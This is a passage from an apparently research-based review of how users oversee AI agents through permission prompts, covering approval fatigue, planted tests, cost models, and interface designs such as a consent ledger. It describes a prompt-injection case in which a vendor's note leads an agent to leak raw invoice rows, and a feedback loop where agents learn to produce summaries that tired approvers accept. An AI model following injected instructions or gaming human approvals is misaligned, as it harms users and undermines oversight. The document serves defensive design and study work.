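Most of the fall in Brier score from 0.164 to 0.143 probably came from people being right more often. Hossain and colleagues read it as better calibration, meaning that confidence matched accuracy more closely, but a Brier score also improves when accuracy rises. People who stated the same confidence every time, equal to their true accuracy, would score 0.174 at the log interface's 77.5% accuracy and 0.155 at 80.8%. That difference of 0.019 is nearly all of the observed 0.021. To isolate calibration, researchers should group the answers by stated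 confidence and check, for example, whether people who say they are 80% sure are right about 80% of the time.

### Planted test prompts as a running check

After a product's release, nobody knows which real requests are harmful, so nobody can calculate an unsafe approval rate from them. Planted test prompts avoid this problem because their makers know the right answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Employers could respond to misses with a break, a change of task or retraining. It is a position paper and does not test the idea on agents, but airports have used a similar method for years.

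In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether it was a stored picture. Under EU rules, screeners who detect too few of these pictures must train again. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million such tests on 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The machines added stored pictures to 2.9% of images.

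Screeners who did better on planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another, so this much larger sample is the best evidence that performance on planted images reflects how well screeners detect real items.

But it takes many tests to score one person reliably. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. They accept 0.7 for a first indication but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 tests and reaching 0.9 about 390.

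If tests appeared at the airport's rate, someone who answers 100 agent prompts a day would need about seven working weeks to reach 100 tests. If she caught three of the first 20, her measured catch rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 36%. A few misses by one person are too little to show that her judgement has degraded, especially without an earlier score to compare, so Mitchell and colleagues go too far in calling missed tests direct evidence of degraded judgement. Pooled results are more useful, because 20 tests on each of 1,000 users would give a product team a precise average for comparing two designs.

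Planted tests could also ease the problem of rare harm. If design A's users saw tests at the airport's rate and learned the answer each time, about 27% of their refusals would be right, instead of 1%. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), students searched for a T among L shapes, with a T present in only 10% of ordinary trials. Adding test trials that always contained a T and showed the answer afterwards helped students find more of the Ts in ordinary trials, with hardly any false alarms.

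The gain depended on how closely the tests matched the real target. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each target grew with how often the tests featured it. Users who practise on commands that delete whole folders may get better at noticing those commands but no better at noticing a calendar invitation that leaks a client's name. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted tests did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each scan.

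Unrealistic tests can overstate how well users spot bad requests. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and found 34% of them unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The airport's screeners detected 88% of planted items, but they would probably find a smaller share of real threats. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (2025), found visual flaws in only one image in six, with a small effect on detection. A similarly unrealistic test of an agent's user would be a request to wipe a server while the agent is booking a taxi. A convincing test has to fit the task, so it is harder to write and more likely to alarm the user.

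The tests also deceive people and take up their time. Airport screeners know that the system monitors them, but not which images it has altered. An agent's maker could likewise tell users that some prompts will be tests, and it should reveal each test as soon as the user answers. If tests made up 3% of prompts and real attacks 0.1%, about 29 in 30 harmful-looking prompts would be tests. A user who had to guess might refuse a real attack, assume it was a test, and let the compromised agent keep running. Each test also adds to the load of prompts that caused the fatigue. An employer can order a break after several misses, but for someone using an agent at home, the product would have to suggest one.

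### Laboratory, field and log data

In a laboratory, researchers know which requests are harmful and can assign people to designs at random, so they can show that a design caused a difference, at least for those people and those requests. They can't easily reproduce the effects of having a user's own files and money at stake, or of seeing harmless prompts for months. Laboratory studies are therefore much better suited to testing whether people can understand a prompt than whether they will still read it months later.

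Field experiments, like the airport data, capture real work and its stakes, but researchers usually know the right answers only for the cases they planted, which can be too easy or too odd. Covert tests help by checking the score on planted cases against a more realistic threat. For agents, a security team could send an employee's agent a booby-trapped email, with safeguards so that approval does no damage.

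Logs cover the most people for the longest time, but they don't show which decisions were correct, so Anthropic had to plant a dangerous command to test whether its 1,053 testers were paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching instead for reviewers who spend no more time on complex work than on simple work, disagree with the agent less as a session goes on, or no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. As with the GitHub reviewers, any of these changes could also occur because the reviewer has become more skilled or the agent has improved.

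Such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, as the same authors point out, and an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. People who know that their review time counts can leave a prompt open while they do something else. Training the agent on approvals is even riskier. If developers treat every approval as a success, the agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as plausible but present no experiment showing that it happens. They recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of oversight before using them for training.

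## Choosing which actions interrupt the user, and when

Once designers have measured the two approval rates, they can also work out whether a prompt is worth showing. A prompt prevents a loss only if the action is harmful and the user refuses it. Every prompt takes up her attention, and refusing a harmless action delays work she wanted done. The model below expresses these effects in dollars. All its numbers except the refusal rates are invented for illustration.

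Ask when p × L × h > c + (1 − p) × f × B

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the action is harmful | 1 in 1,000 |
| L | Loss if a harmful action goes ahead | $10,000 |
| h | Chance that the user refuses a harmful action | 17% early in a session, 5% after 50 prompts |
| f | Chance that the user refuses a harmless action | 3% |
| c | Cost of the user's attention | $0.25 |
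| B | Cost of a wrong refusal | $5 |

The values of h come from Anthropic's paid testers, and f is the share of all permission requests that Claude Code users reject. The attention cost assumes 15 seconds from someone whose time is worth $60 an hour.

Each prompt costs about $0.40, of which $0.25 is for the user's attention and $0.15 is for the occasional wrong refusal. Early in a session, a prompt prevents $1.70 of expected loss, so it is well worth showing. After 50 prompts it prevents only $0.50, and if h fell below 4%, it would cost more than it saved.

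If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, each action still carries an expected loss of $1. A prompt would prevent at most 17 cents of that loss, which is less than the cost of asking. The designer needs some other safeguard, such as a sandbox, an automated reviewer or a way to undo the action.

The chance of harm can also change during a task. Sending a message might be harmful one time in 10,000 when the agent has read only the user's own notes, but one time in 1,000 after it has opened an email from a stranger. On these numbers, sending a message would need a prompt after the agent opens the email but not before, so a fixed list of actions that need approval would be wrong in one of the two cases.

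Nobody knows p precisely, and an attacker will try to make a harmful action look like one with a low p. An average also doesn't reflect how badly a single loss can hurt, so someone who cannot afford to lose $10,000 should be willing to answer more prompts than the formula implies.

According to an abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* (2009), people who ignore security advice are acting rationally, because the effort of following it far outweighs the harm the attacks would do them. By that reasoning, a user who clicks "Allow" without reading may be right about most of her prompts, but she can't tell which ones are the exceptions.

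### Every prompt uses the same attention

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a prompt can make later ones less effective. Suppose that repetition alone causes the fall from 17% to 5%, and does so evenly over 50 prompts. Each prompt then lowers h by 0.24 percentage points for all the prompts after it. With $10 of expected loss at stake each time, that reduces the value of every later prompt by 2.4 cents, or $1.20 over the next 50. This brings the total cost of the first prompt to about $1.60, nearly as much as its $1.70 benefit.

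A prompt about listing the files in a folder would reduce users' attention to later prompts just as much, while preventing almost no loss itself. The exact amounts depend on the assumption about repetition, which Anthropic's experiment could not confirm. Attention also partly recovers after a break.

Böhme and Grossklags argue in *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) that every false alarm or needless question leaves users with less attention for everything else that needs it. They treat this as an externality, the economic term for a harm that falls on others, and discuss a tax on the use of attention, modelled on pollution taxes.

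Agents are especially prone to interrupting users too often because many parties can demand a confirmation. A ride company, an email service and the user's employer may each want one, if only to avoid blame later. Each is barely inconvenienced by asking, but the user has to answer all the prompts. The host application could discourage unnecessary prompts by limiting how many each tool can show per day.

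### How often to check a long task

A user can check an agent's work at a few points along the way instead of approving individual actions. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where to place those checks so that the user gets a correct result in the least time.

In the first part of the study, eight people supervised three existing agents on tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. When a result was wrong, people usually reviewed the agent's steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, explained the correction and waited while the agent redid the rest.

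The model adds up the time that these stages take. If the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j, the expected time to finish the task is:

T(i, j) = C(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D(m) + K(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

C(j) is the time the check takes, P(i, j) is the chance that all the steps since i were correct, and V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j. The sum covers every step m where the first mistake could have happened, and Q(m) is the chance that it happened there. The brackets contain the time to find the mistake (D), explain the correction (K), redo steps m to j (R) and finish the task from the last correct step. A program starts at the end of the task and works backwards, trying every possible position for the next check.

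Errors add up quickly in a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only 35% of the time. When it goes wrong, the first mistake comes on average between steps four and five, so a user who checks only at the end must wait while the agent repeats about six steps.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community, using a simulated agent with scripted mistakes. Each person supervised an online shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game, each with 8 to 16 steps. They did each task once with a single check at the end and once with checks at the calculated points. The extra checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

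Checks along the way reduced the time by about 29% when the agent made a mistake early and by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

The 13.5% time saving appears to cover only runs in which the agent made a mistake, since the statistical test has 144 pairs of runs, which matches 48 people each completing the three tasks with errors. By the model's accuracy figures, about a third of runs would contain no mistake, and the extra checks would only add time to those, so the average saving over all runs would be smaller. The experiment also had no group that approved every step, so it can't show how much time the schedule would save compared with per-action approval.

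The researchers compared their schedule with randomly placed checks in a computer simulation. With very few checks, repairs took a long time, and with very many, answering the checks took too long. The calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random policy. For tasks made of similar steps, the number of checks seems to matter more than their position. If some steps are much less reliable than others, position matters more, and the model places checks closer together around those steps.

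The model's main limit for security decisions is that it accounts only for time. When an agent gets 99% of its steps right, the model recommends a single check at the end of a 16-step task, although about 15% of such runs would contain a mistake. A check at the end is reasonable for a shopping cart, which the agent can fill again, but it comes too late if the agent may already have sent a confidential file to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

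They also suggest updating the agent's estimated accuracy as it works, so that successful steps lead to fewer checks. This works better for catching ordinary mistakes than for catching attacks, because most of the checks may be gone by the time the agent opens an email with hidden instructions.

### Sorting actions by the damage they can do

Designers rarely know the probability p of a loss, but they can often judge its size L. L depends largely on whether someone can reverse the action, how many people or systems it reaches, and how sensitive the data is. An interface can sort actions into tiers by L and interrupt the user only for the highest tier.

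Part of the airport errand might be sorted like this:

| Action | Can the user reverse it? | Reach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the files in the folder | Nothing changes | The user's computer | Proceed |
| Move invoices into a subfolder | Yes | The user's computer | Proceed and record it |
| Move duplicate files to the trash | Yes, until someone empties the trash | The user's computer | Proceed and show a notice with an undo button |
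| Book a car for $62 | Perhaps, for a fee | The user's card and the ride company | Ask, unless the user has already accepted the price |
| Send the reply | No | Another person | Ask |
| Erase duplicate files permanently | No | The user's computer | Ask |

A designer can avoid some prompts by giving the agent a reversible version of a tool. For example, erasing files needs a prompt, but moving them to the trash does the same job for the user without one, because the user can restore them.

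Anthropic used a similar ranking to grade harm in Claude Code sessions after the fact. On its scale from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Anthropic also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. An interface could use both scales before the agent acts, because deleting a database is much more likely to be a mistake if the user never asked for it.

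Tiers work less well when the harm comes from a combination of actions. Reading a client list may be harmless, and so may posting a summary to a shared page, but together they can publish the clients' names. To catch this, the software has to raise the tier of posting once the agent has read the list. Some harmful proposals in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were of this kind.

### Ways products reduce the number of prompts

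Wang and colleagues mapped the strategies for reducing prompt fatigue in 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plug-ins. Only five of the papers study user approval while the agent runs, so designers have had little research on a mechanism that most products use.

| Strategy | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remember "always allow" answers | Claude Code, Manus | Each answer permanently widens what the agent may do |
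| Ask only when an action would leave the sandbox | Codex, GitHub Copilot | Fails if the sandbox contains too much |
| Ask only above a certain estimated risk | RTBAS, a research system | Fails if the estimate is wrong |
| Approve a plan | Devin; ACE, a research system | Later actions can differ from the plan |
| Approve a whole session | Copilot CLI | One answer covers actions nobody has seen yet |
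| Skip approval | Cursor's Auto-Run mode | The user sees no question at all |

Remembering the user's answers, a kind of standing rule, is the most common strategy in the products. Asking only when an action would reach outside the sandbox can remove most of the prompts. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%, which would reduce 50 prompts in a session to 8. If users do refuse less often as prompts repeat, they would answer those 8 with much of their early vigilance.

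Wang and colleagues regard risk estimates as the most promising approach. They report that RTBAS prevented every targeted attack in experiments while reducing the agent's usefulness by only 2%. This is evidence that the idea can work, but it doesn't prove that it will hold up in use, where an attacker who knows how the software estimates risk may do better than the attacks in a fixed test.

They also say that no production system had adopted risk-based screening by April 2026. But their own survey lists Cursor among the systems that ask only above a risk threshold, which makes the claim hard to accept without qualification. The claim is also out of date. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have sent each action to an automated reviewer that aims to block the irreversible or destructive ones.

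### Approving the plan before the work starts

An agent that shows its plan before acting lets the user settle several decisions at once. The traveller could see that the agent intends to check the calendar, book a car, answer the email and tidy the folder, and remove the folder task before the agent starts. Devin, a programming agent, stops for approval of its plan and again when it has code changes to submit.

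Reviewing a plan is especially useful for catching misunderstandings. Zhou and colleagues found that early mistakes waste the most time, and note that these often come from badly communicated goals. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents that could ask clarifying questions successfully completed up to 74% more software tasks than agents that could not. The experiment did not measure security, but an agent that misunderstands its task is also more likely to overreach.

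Anthropic reported that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single requests, but these rates do not show that people judge security thirteen times better when they see a plan.

A plan contains many decisions, and the user can reject it over any one of them. Suppose a plan covers 16 actions, and the user would refuse each one 3% of the time, independently of the others. She would reject 39% of such plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without paying any more attention to a plan than to a prompt. Bundling alone could therefore produce the whole difference in rejection rates, but this is only one possible explanation, because real decisions aren't independent and Anthropic does not say how long the plans were.

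Many rejections may also have had nothing to do with security, and Anthropic doesn't report the reasons. Rejecting a plan disrupts less because the agent has not started, whereas refusing a command halfway through can leave a job unfinished. B in the cost model is therefore lower for a plan, so an equally careful user should reject plans more often than commands.

A fair test would put the same harmful action in a plan for some users and in a single prompt for others, and measure how often each group rejects harmless work. Anthropic planted its dangerous commands only in single prompts. A harmful step might be easier to notice in a plan because the user is thinking about the whole task, or harder to notice if it is the ninth of fourteen steps and has a label such as "clean up temporary files".

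Even a perfect review of the plan would miss what the agent has not yet encountered. When the traveller approves "answer the colleague's email", the agent has not yet written the reply, and the email may contain a prompt injection. The price may also rise during the booking, or a folder may turn out to contain someone else's files.

An agent can also deviate from its plan even when no one is attacking it. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, the most common error was a mismatch between the step the agent described and the action it took. In one hotel search, the selected start date was July 4 in the list of steps but July 9 in the screenshot.

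A plan can replace later prompts only if the host application turns it into limits and enforces them. The application could turn "Book a car" into permission for one payment of up to $70 to one ride company. The agent could book a $62 ride without another question, but a $30 insurance purchase would trigger a prompt. Where the plan can't set a precise limit, as with the text of an email, the user still has to see the actual action.

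### Notices that do not stop the work

A small notice can replace the prompt for some decisions. Google tried this in Chrome for websites' requests to send notifications. In March 2020, these requests made up 74% of Chrome's permission prompts, and users granted about a tenth of them on desktop and a fifth on Android.

In *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*, Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021) tested a quieter version of the permission prompt, which showed a crossed-out bell. Users could still turn notifications on, or they could ignore the bell. According to slides by Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024) for *Don’t Interrupt Me*, Chrome used the quiet version if a site was among the 5% with the lowest grant rates, if the user had refused three prompts in a row within 28 days, or if the user had chosen it in the settings.

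In an experiment with more than 40 million users, the quiet version reduced unnecessary actions on the prompts by up to 30% and lowered the grant rate by less than 5%. The quiet version also works somewhat like the tax on attention. A website whose requests nearly everyone refuses can no longer interrupt users, which gives its owner a reason to ask less often or at a better moment. Agent makers could treat tools the same way if they pooled their users' refusals.

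The design does not transfer directly to agents, because users approve nearly all of their requests but refuse most notification requests from websites. When a Chrome user ignores the bell, the website doesn't get permission, which is usually what she wants. Most of an agent's work would stop if it treated silence as refusal, but if it treated silence as approval, it could take a harmful action without the user noticing.

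The right default depends on the action. If users usually refuse an optional extra, the agent can leave it out and display "Travel insurance not added. Add it for $30?" If users usually approve an action and can reverse it, the agent can act first and then display "12 invoices moved. Undo?" Users usually want an email sent but cannot take it back, so the agent needs to ask and wait for an answer before sending it.

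Users can also miss notices. An undo button that lasts thirty seconds doesn't help a user who doesn't look at the screen until the next day. The Chrome experiment measured how people responded to requests that did little harm when ignored, so it can't show how many would notice a dangerous action in time.

### Waiting for a break in the user's work

While an agent works, its user is often doing something else. In a laboratory experiment by Bailey and Konstan, summarised by Bilogrevic and colleagues, interruptions during a task caused twice as many errors and up to 106% more annoyance compared with interruptions between tasks. In a phone study by Fischer and others, people dealt with notifications faster and completed more of the requested actions when the notifications arrived between tasks.

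Interruptions do the most harm when the work is complex and the question is unrelated to it. Someone sorting photos may not mind a question about a taxi, but someone checking a contract will have to reread the clause afterwards, or will click "Allow" to get back to it. These experiments support better timing as a way to reduce the attention that interruptions take. They only suggest that it would also improve decisions, because none of them measured how well people judge dangerous requests from an agent.

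Software can look for suitable moments to interrupt, such as when the user sends an email or switches between applications. Okoshi and others chose moments based on both phone use and physical activity, and people reported 71.8% less workload than with a system based on phone use alone.

While a request waits, the agent may be unable to continue. The application can reduce this idle time by reordering the work. In the airport errand, the agent can draft the reply, hold it unsent and tidy the downloads folder while the traveller finishes her phone call. She can then review the draft and the ride together. But if ten requests pile up before she is free, an "Approve all" button would bring back the problem the delay was meant to solve.

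The host application can often handle an urgent case without interrupting the user immediately. If the agent suddenly tries to send a client list to an unknown address, the application can hold that action at once and ask the user about it when she next pauses. She needs an immediate alert only if harm is already under way and she can do something about it, such as when a payment has gone through but her bank can still stop it.

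## What a permission prompt should show

The user has to decide on a waiting request from what is on the screen. Often that is little more than the tool call, which contains everything the software needs to carry out the action but little that helps a person judge it.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent later requests permission to email a file. The table shows how to rebuild the prompt one line at a time.

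| Line added | What the prompt now shows | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Raw call | `send_mail(to="k.lind@audit.example", attach="report.csv")` | What the call does, if she doesn't read code |
| Effect | "Email a file to someone outside the company" | Which file, and to whom |
| Data and recipient | "report.csv, to your external auditor" | Whether this breaks her instruction |
| Her restriction | "You wrote: summary totals only" | Whether the file contains only totals |
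| Origin of the data | "The agent copied raw invoice rows into this file (steps 3 and 4)" | Whether she could repair a mistake |
| Reversibility | "You can't take the email back after sending it" | |

The scenario comes from Hossain and colleagues, but the wording of the prompt is invented. The application can fill in only the first three lines from the call and an address book, so improving a prompt takes more than rewording it. To show her restriction, the application must have kept her original request. To show where the data came from, it needs a record of the earlier steps, and to show whether she can undo the action, it needs information about how the email service works.

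### A forbidden result from permitted steps

In the scenario, the agent reads a vendor's note that contains a prompt injection. It follows the injected instructions and copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The request gives her no reason to refuse, but approving it would disclose the rows she wanted to keep private.

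Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. They distinguish it from a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, which is visible in the call itself. Highlighting the recipient's address helps with a local violation but not with the invoice file, because the address is correct.

Their proposed interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, relies on a record of what each tool call read, wrote or shared. Software outside the agent keeps this record from the calls themselves, so it never depends on the agent's account of its work. For every file, the record includes the file's ancestry, meaning the data that went into it. When the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

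L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

If the agent combines a price list with the invoice rows, the result counts as a descendant of the invoice rows, even if its content comes only from the price list. The rule errs towards including too much, so that sensitive data does not drop out of the record when the agent copies or renames a file.

A file of permitted totals and a file of copied rows both come from the raw invoice rows, so tracing the outgoing file to its source would not show whether it breaks the user's restriction. The software also has to check how the agent derived the file and compare this with the restriction. The prompt should be equally precise. "Built the file from raw invoice rows" would also be true of a harmless file of totals, so "copied raw invoice rows into the file" is better if the record supports it.

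Before a consequential action, the software returns one of three verdicts: "unknown" if the record is incomplete, "violation" if the combined effect breaks the user's policy, and "allowed" otherwise. Keeping "unknown" separate prevents the software from treating missing evidence as evidence of safety.

Hossain and colleagues derived the prompt from four principles:

1. Restate the user's restriction in her own words, so that she doesn't have to remember it.
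2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient from the record instead of the agent's paraphrase.
3. Combine the pending action and the relevant earlier steps into one statement of the consequence.
4. Link that statement to the recorded events behind it, and show any gaps in the evidence.

The application must also execute exactly the action it displayed, and ask again if any value changes after the user has reviewed it.

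### More facts, or better arranged facts

An experiment with 80 volunteers compared four interfaces. Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with a short description to 43.3% with exact values, 32.5% with the user's restriction and a full log, and 24.2% with the ledger. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well volunteers distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones, rose from 1.26 to 1.77.

The first two changes, which added facts, together reduced unsafe approvals from 66 of 120 harmful requests to 39, a drop of 22.5 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues do not report a confidence interval for this difference. Assuming that every answer is independent gives an interval of about 10 to 35 points, which is probably too narrow. The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

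The gain from arranging the facts is much less certain. The ledger contained nothing that was missing from the log, so the comparison isolates the effect of the arrangement. The adjusted difference was 7.9 points, but its 95% interval includes zero. The ledger also saved about five seconds per decision (interval 0.1 to 11 seconds). A designer who already keeps the record has good reason to try the ledger, but the experiment doesn't establish that it makes approvals safer.

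The researchers added the user's restriction and the log at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The restriction is a line or two long, while the log can run to 12 steps. If the restriction produced most of the improvement, a prompt could leave out the log and save much of the 15 seconds that the two together added to the median decision. A fifth version, with the exact values and the restriction but no log, would have answered this.

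In 12-step tasks, people approved fewer harmful requests with the ledger (13 of 60) than with the log (20 of 60). But when the violation hinged on a dependency across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either version. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain data that has passed through several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. These groups are small and overlap, so the pattern is only a hypothesis to test in the next experiment.

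The unpaid volunteers came from social media communities. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance or say whether they assigned people to the four versions at random. Even though half of the requests were harmful, people using the best version approved about one in four of the harmful ones.

### When the prompt itself is wrong

All the consequence statements in the experiment were correct, but a product would need software to produce them. Hossain and colleagues tested their software separately on 120 harmful actions and 120 harmless ones. It identified 107 of the harmful actions, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised false alarms about five of the harmless actions.

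The software identified 86% of the cumulative violations when it used every part of the record. That share fell to 60% without the links between files, to 20% without any memory of earlier steps, and to 38% without the comparison with the user's own restriction. Removing that comparison also raised false alarms from 5 to 15, so a general warning about sensitive data is a poor substitute for the limit the user set.

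The same software can also block actions without prompting the user. In tests with two small language models as agents, each attacked in 120 runs, blocking reduced the number of runs that ended in an unauthorized action from 52 to 6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 58 to 7 for Qwen3-8B. But each agent completed four fewer tasks in 120 harmless runs.

These results depend on a complete record. When the researchers withheld part of it, the software identified only 64% of cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. Many real tools will not report everything they do. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending "unknown" cases to the user and stating what evidence is missing. A message such as "I can't tell where this file came from" would be useful, but a user who receives it all day will soon ignore it.

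A missed violation could do more harm with a ledger than with a plain prompt, because the user would see a tidy statement of the consequence, apparently backed by evidence, and might trust it more than a file name. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose an experiment with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. Until someone runs it, nobody knows whether users would open the linked events and notice the mistake.

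Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a new display helped people find errors in agents' traces faster but also increased their false confidence. They also cite work showing that explanations can make people rely too much on a system unless the explanations make its claims easier to check.

A permission prompt should show recorded facts that the user can check. For example, "The agent copied these rows at step 3", with a link to the rows, lets a bookkeeper decide in a few seconds, while "The auditor needs this file to finish the review" sounds reasonable but gives her nothing to check. The agent's reason can still be useful when she doesn't understand why it wants something. The prompt should label that reason as the agent's own account and keep it apart from the recorded facts, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will probably also give a mistaken reason.

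### What people look at

A complete prompt helps only if people read the relevant part of it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission prompts. They report how people say they handle a request:

| Reported habit | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
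| Read the request carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim it | 33.6% |
| Check the file it names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some people reported more than one habit. Respondents were describing their own behavior and probably overstated how careful they are. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, and people with strong opinions about agents may have been more likely to answer.

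Users' checking habits suggest how to order a prompt. Someone who checks only the file name would approve `report.csv` and miss the problem, which is in the contents. The first line should state the action and the fact most likely to change the decision, for example "Send raw invoice rows to your auditor?" The file path and the full command can go underneath.

About 77% of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when the request is unexpected. Two thirds said they are less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task. A prompt can make a mismatch easier to see by showing the task next to the action, as in "Your task: tidy the downloads folder. Requested action: change a system setting."

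A permission prompt has to name the data as well as the type of access, because read-only access can still expose sensitive data such as a password file. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access, but 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

Practitioners also consider whether they can recover from a mistake. One relied on backups and on Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of files, and preferred to carry out justified deletions personally. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether the user can reverse an action and how. For example, a prompt could say "Deletes 40 files. You can restore them from the trash for 30 days" or "Deletes 40 files permanently." A prompt that shows only a delete command leaves this out. The researchers based the recommendation on what people said matters to them and did not test whether such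 a line changes what people approve.

### Making users look before they approve

Designers can add friction, meaning extra effort or delay before the user can approve. Useful friction directs that effort to the field the user needs to read. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues blocked only the riskier button, so users could refuse or close the dialog at any time. The obstacle appeared only when they moved the mouse towards that button.

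The researchers tested this on people who were not yet used to the designs and believed the risk was real. They asked paid online workers to review three games. The third site, which the researchers secretly ran, showed a dialog asking to install software from either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". The 2,277 people who reached the dialog each saw one of 12 designs.

With the plain dialog, 63% of people installed the genuine software and 61% installed the fake, so the publisher's name made almost no difference (d′ was 0.06 by the formula used for the agent prompts). When people had to retype the publisher's name, 60% installed the genuine software but only 32% installed the fake, for a d′ of 0.70. A five-second wait with a moving highlight worked about as well, with a d′ of 0.73. A small extra pop-up with a request to look at the publisher's name helped much less, and 55% of those who saw it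 installed the fake.

Retyping mainly helped people notice the publisher. The share who installed the fake and afterwards couldn't identify its publisher fell from 51% to 8%, but the share who installed it and could name the suspicious publisher rose from 10% to 24%. In a pilot, people who had recognised the error often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Drawing attention to a field doesn't help someone who reads it and misjudges the danger, so an agent's prompt also has to make the consequence clear.

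Friction can also make people refuse safe and unsafe requests alike. In a follow-up experiment, a game asked for access either to a harmless website cookie or to every file on the computer. With the plain dialog, 57% granted the cookie and 51% granted the files. A ten-second wait cut those rates to 24% and 19%, but people got no better at telling the requests apart (d′ was 0.17 without the wait and 0.16 with it). Retyping raised d′ to 0.74, though it also cut grants of the harmless cookie to 23%. Only 28 to 37 people saw each version with friction, so these values are rough.

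An agent's user will see the same prompt many times. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues measured the effect of repetition in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014) by varying how often people practised on a harmless dialog before its text changed to an instruction to press "No". Designs that forced people to interact with the text seemed resistant to habituation. Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in *Replication* (2019) and found that swiping the mouse across the text still helped, but less and less. The table shows how many people followed the new instruction the first time it appeared.

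| Practice dialogs | Plain, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

After 20 practice dialogs in the replication, people who had to swipe were still about two and a half times as likely to notice the change. But the share of them who noticed it had fallen by a third, so the claim that swiping resists habituation looks too strong. People supervising a coding agent will also often see more than 20 dialogs in an afternoon.

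Busse and colleagues then tested the effect of losing money for mistakes in an experiment with 1,236 people. Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each message they correctly accepted, up to 50 cents, but lost the whole sum if they accepted a message from an unknown sender. These small stakes reduced the share of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. Twenty practice dialogs increased that share by 16 points. Swiping reduced it by about 18 points after those 20 dialogs, but hardly at all after one or three. Participants knew that their task was to judge the messages, whereas an agent's user is usually trying to get something else done.

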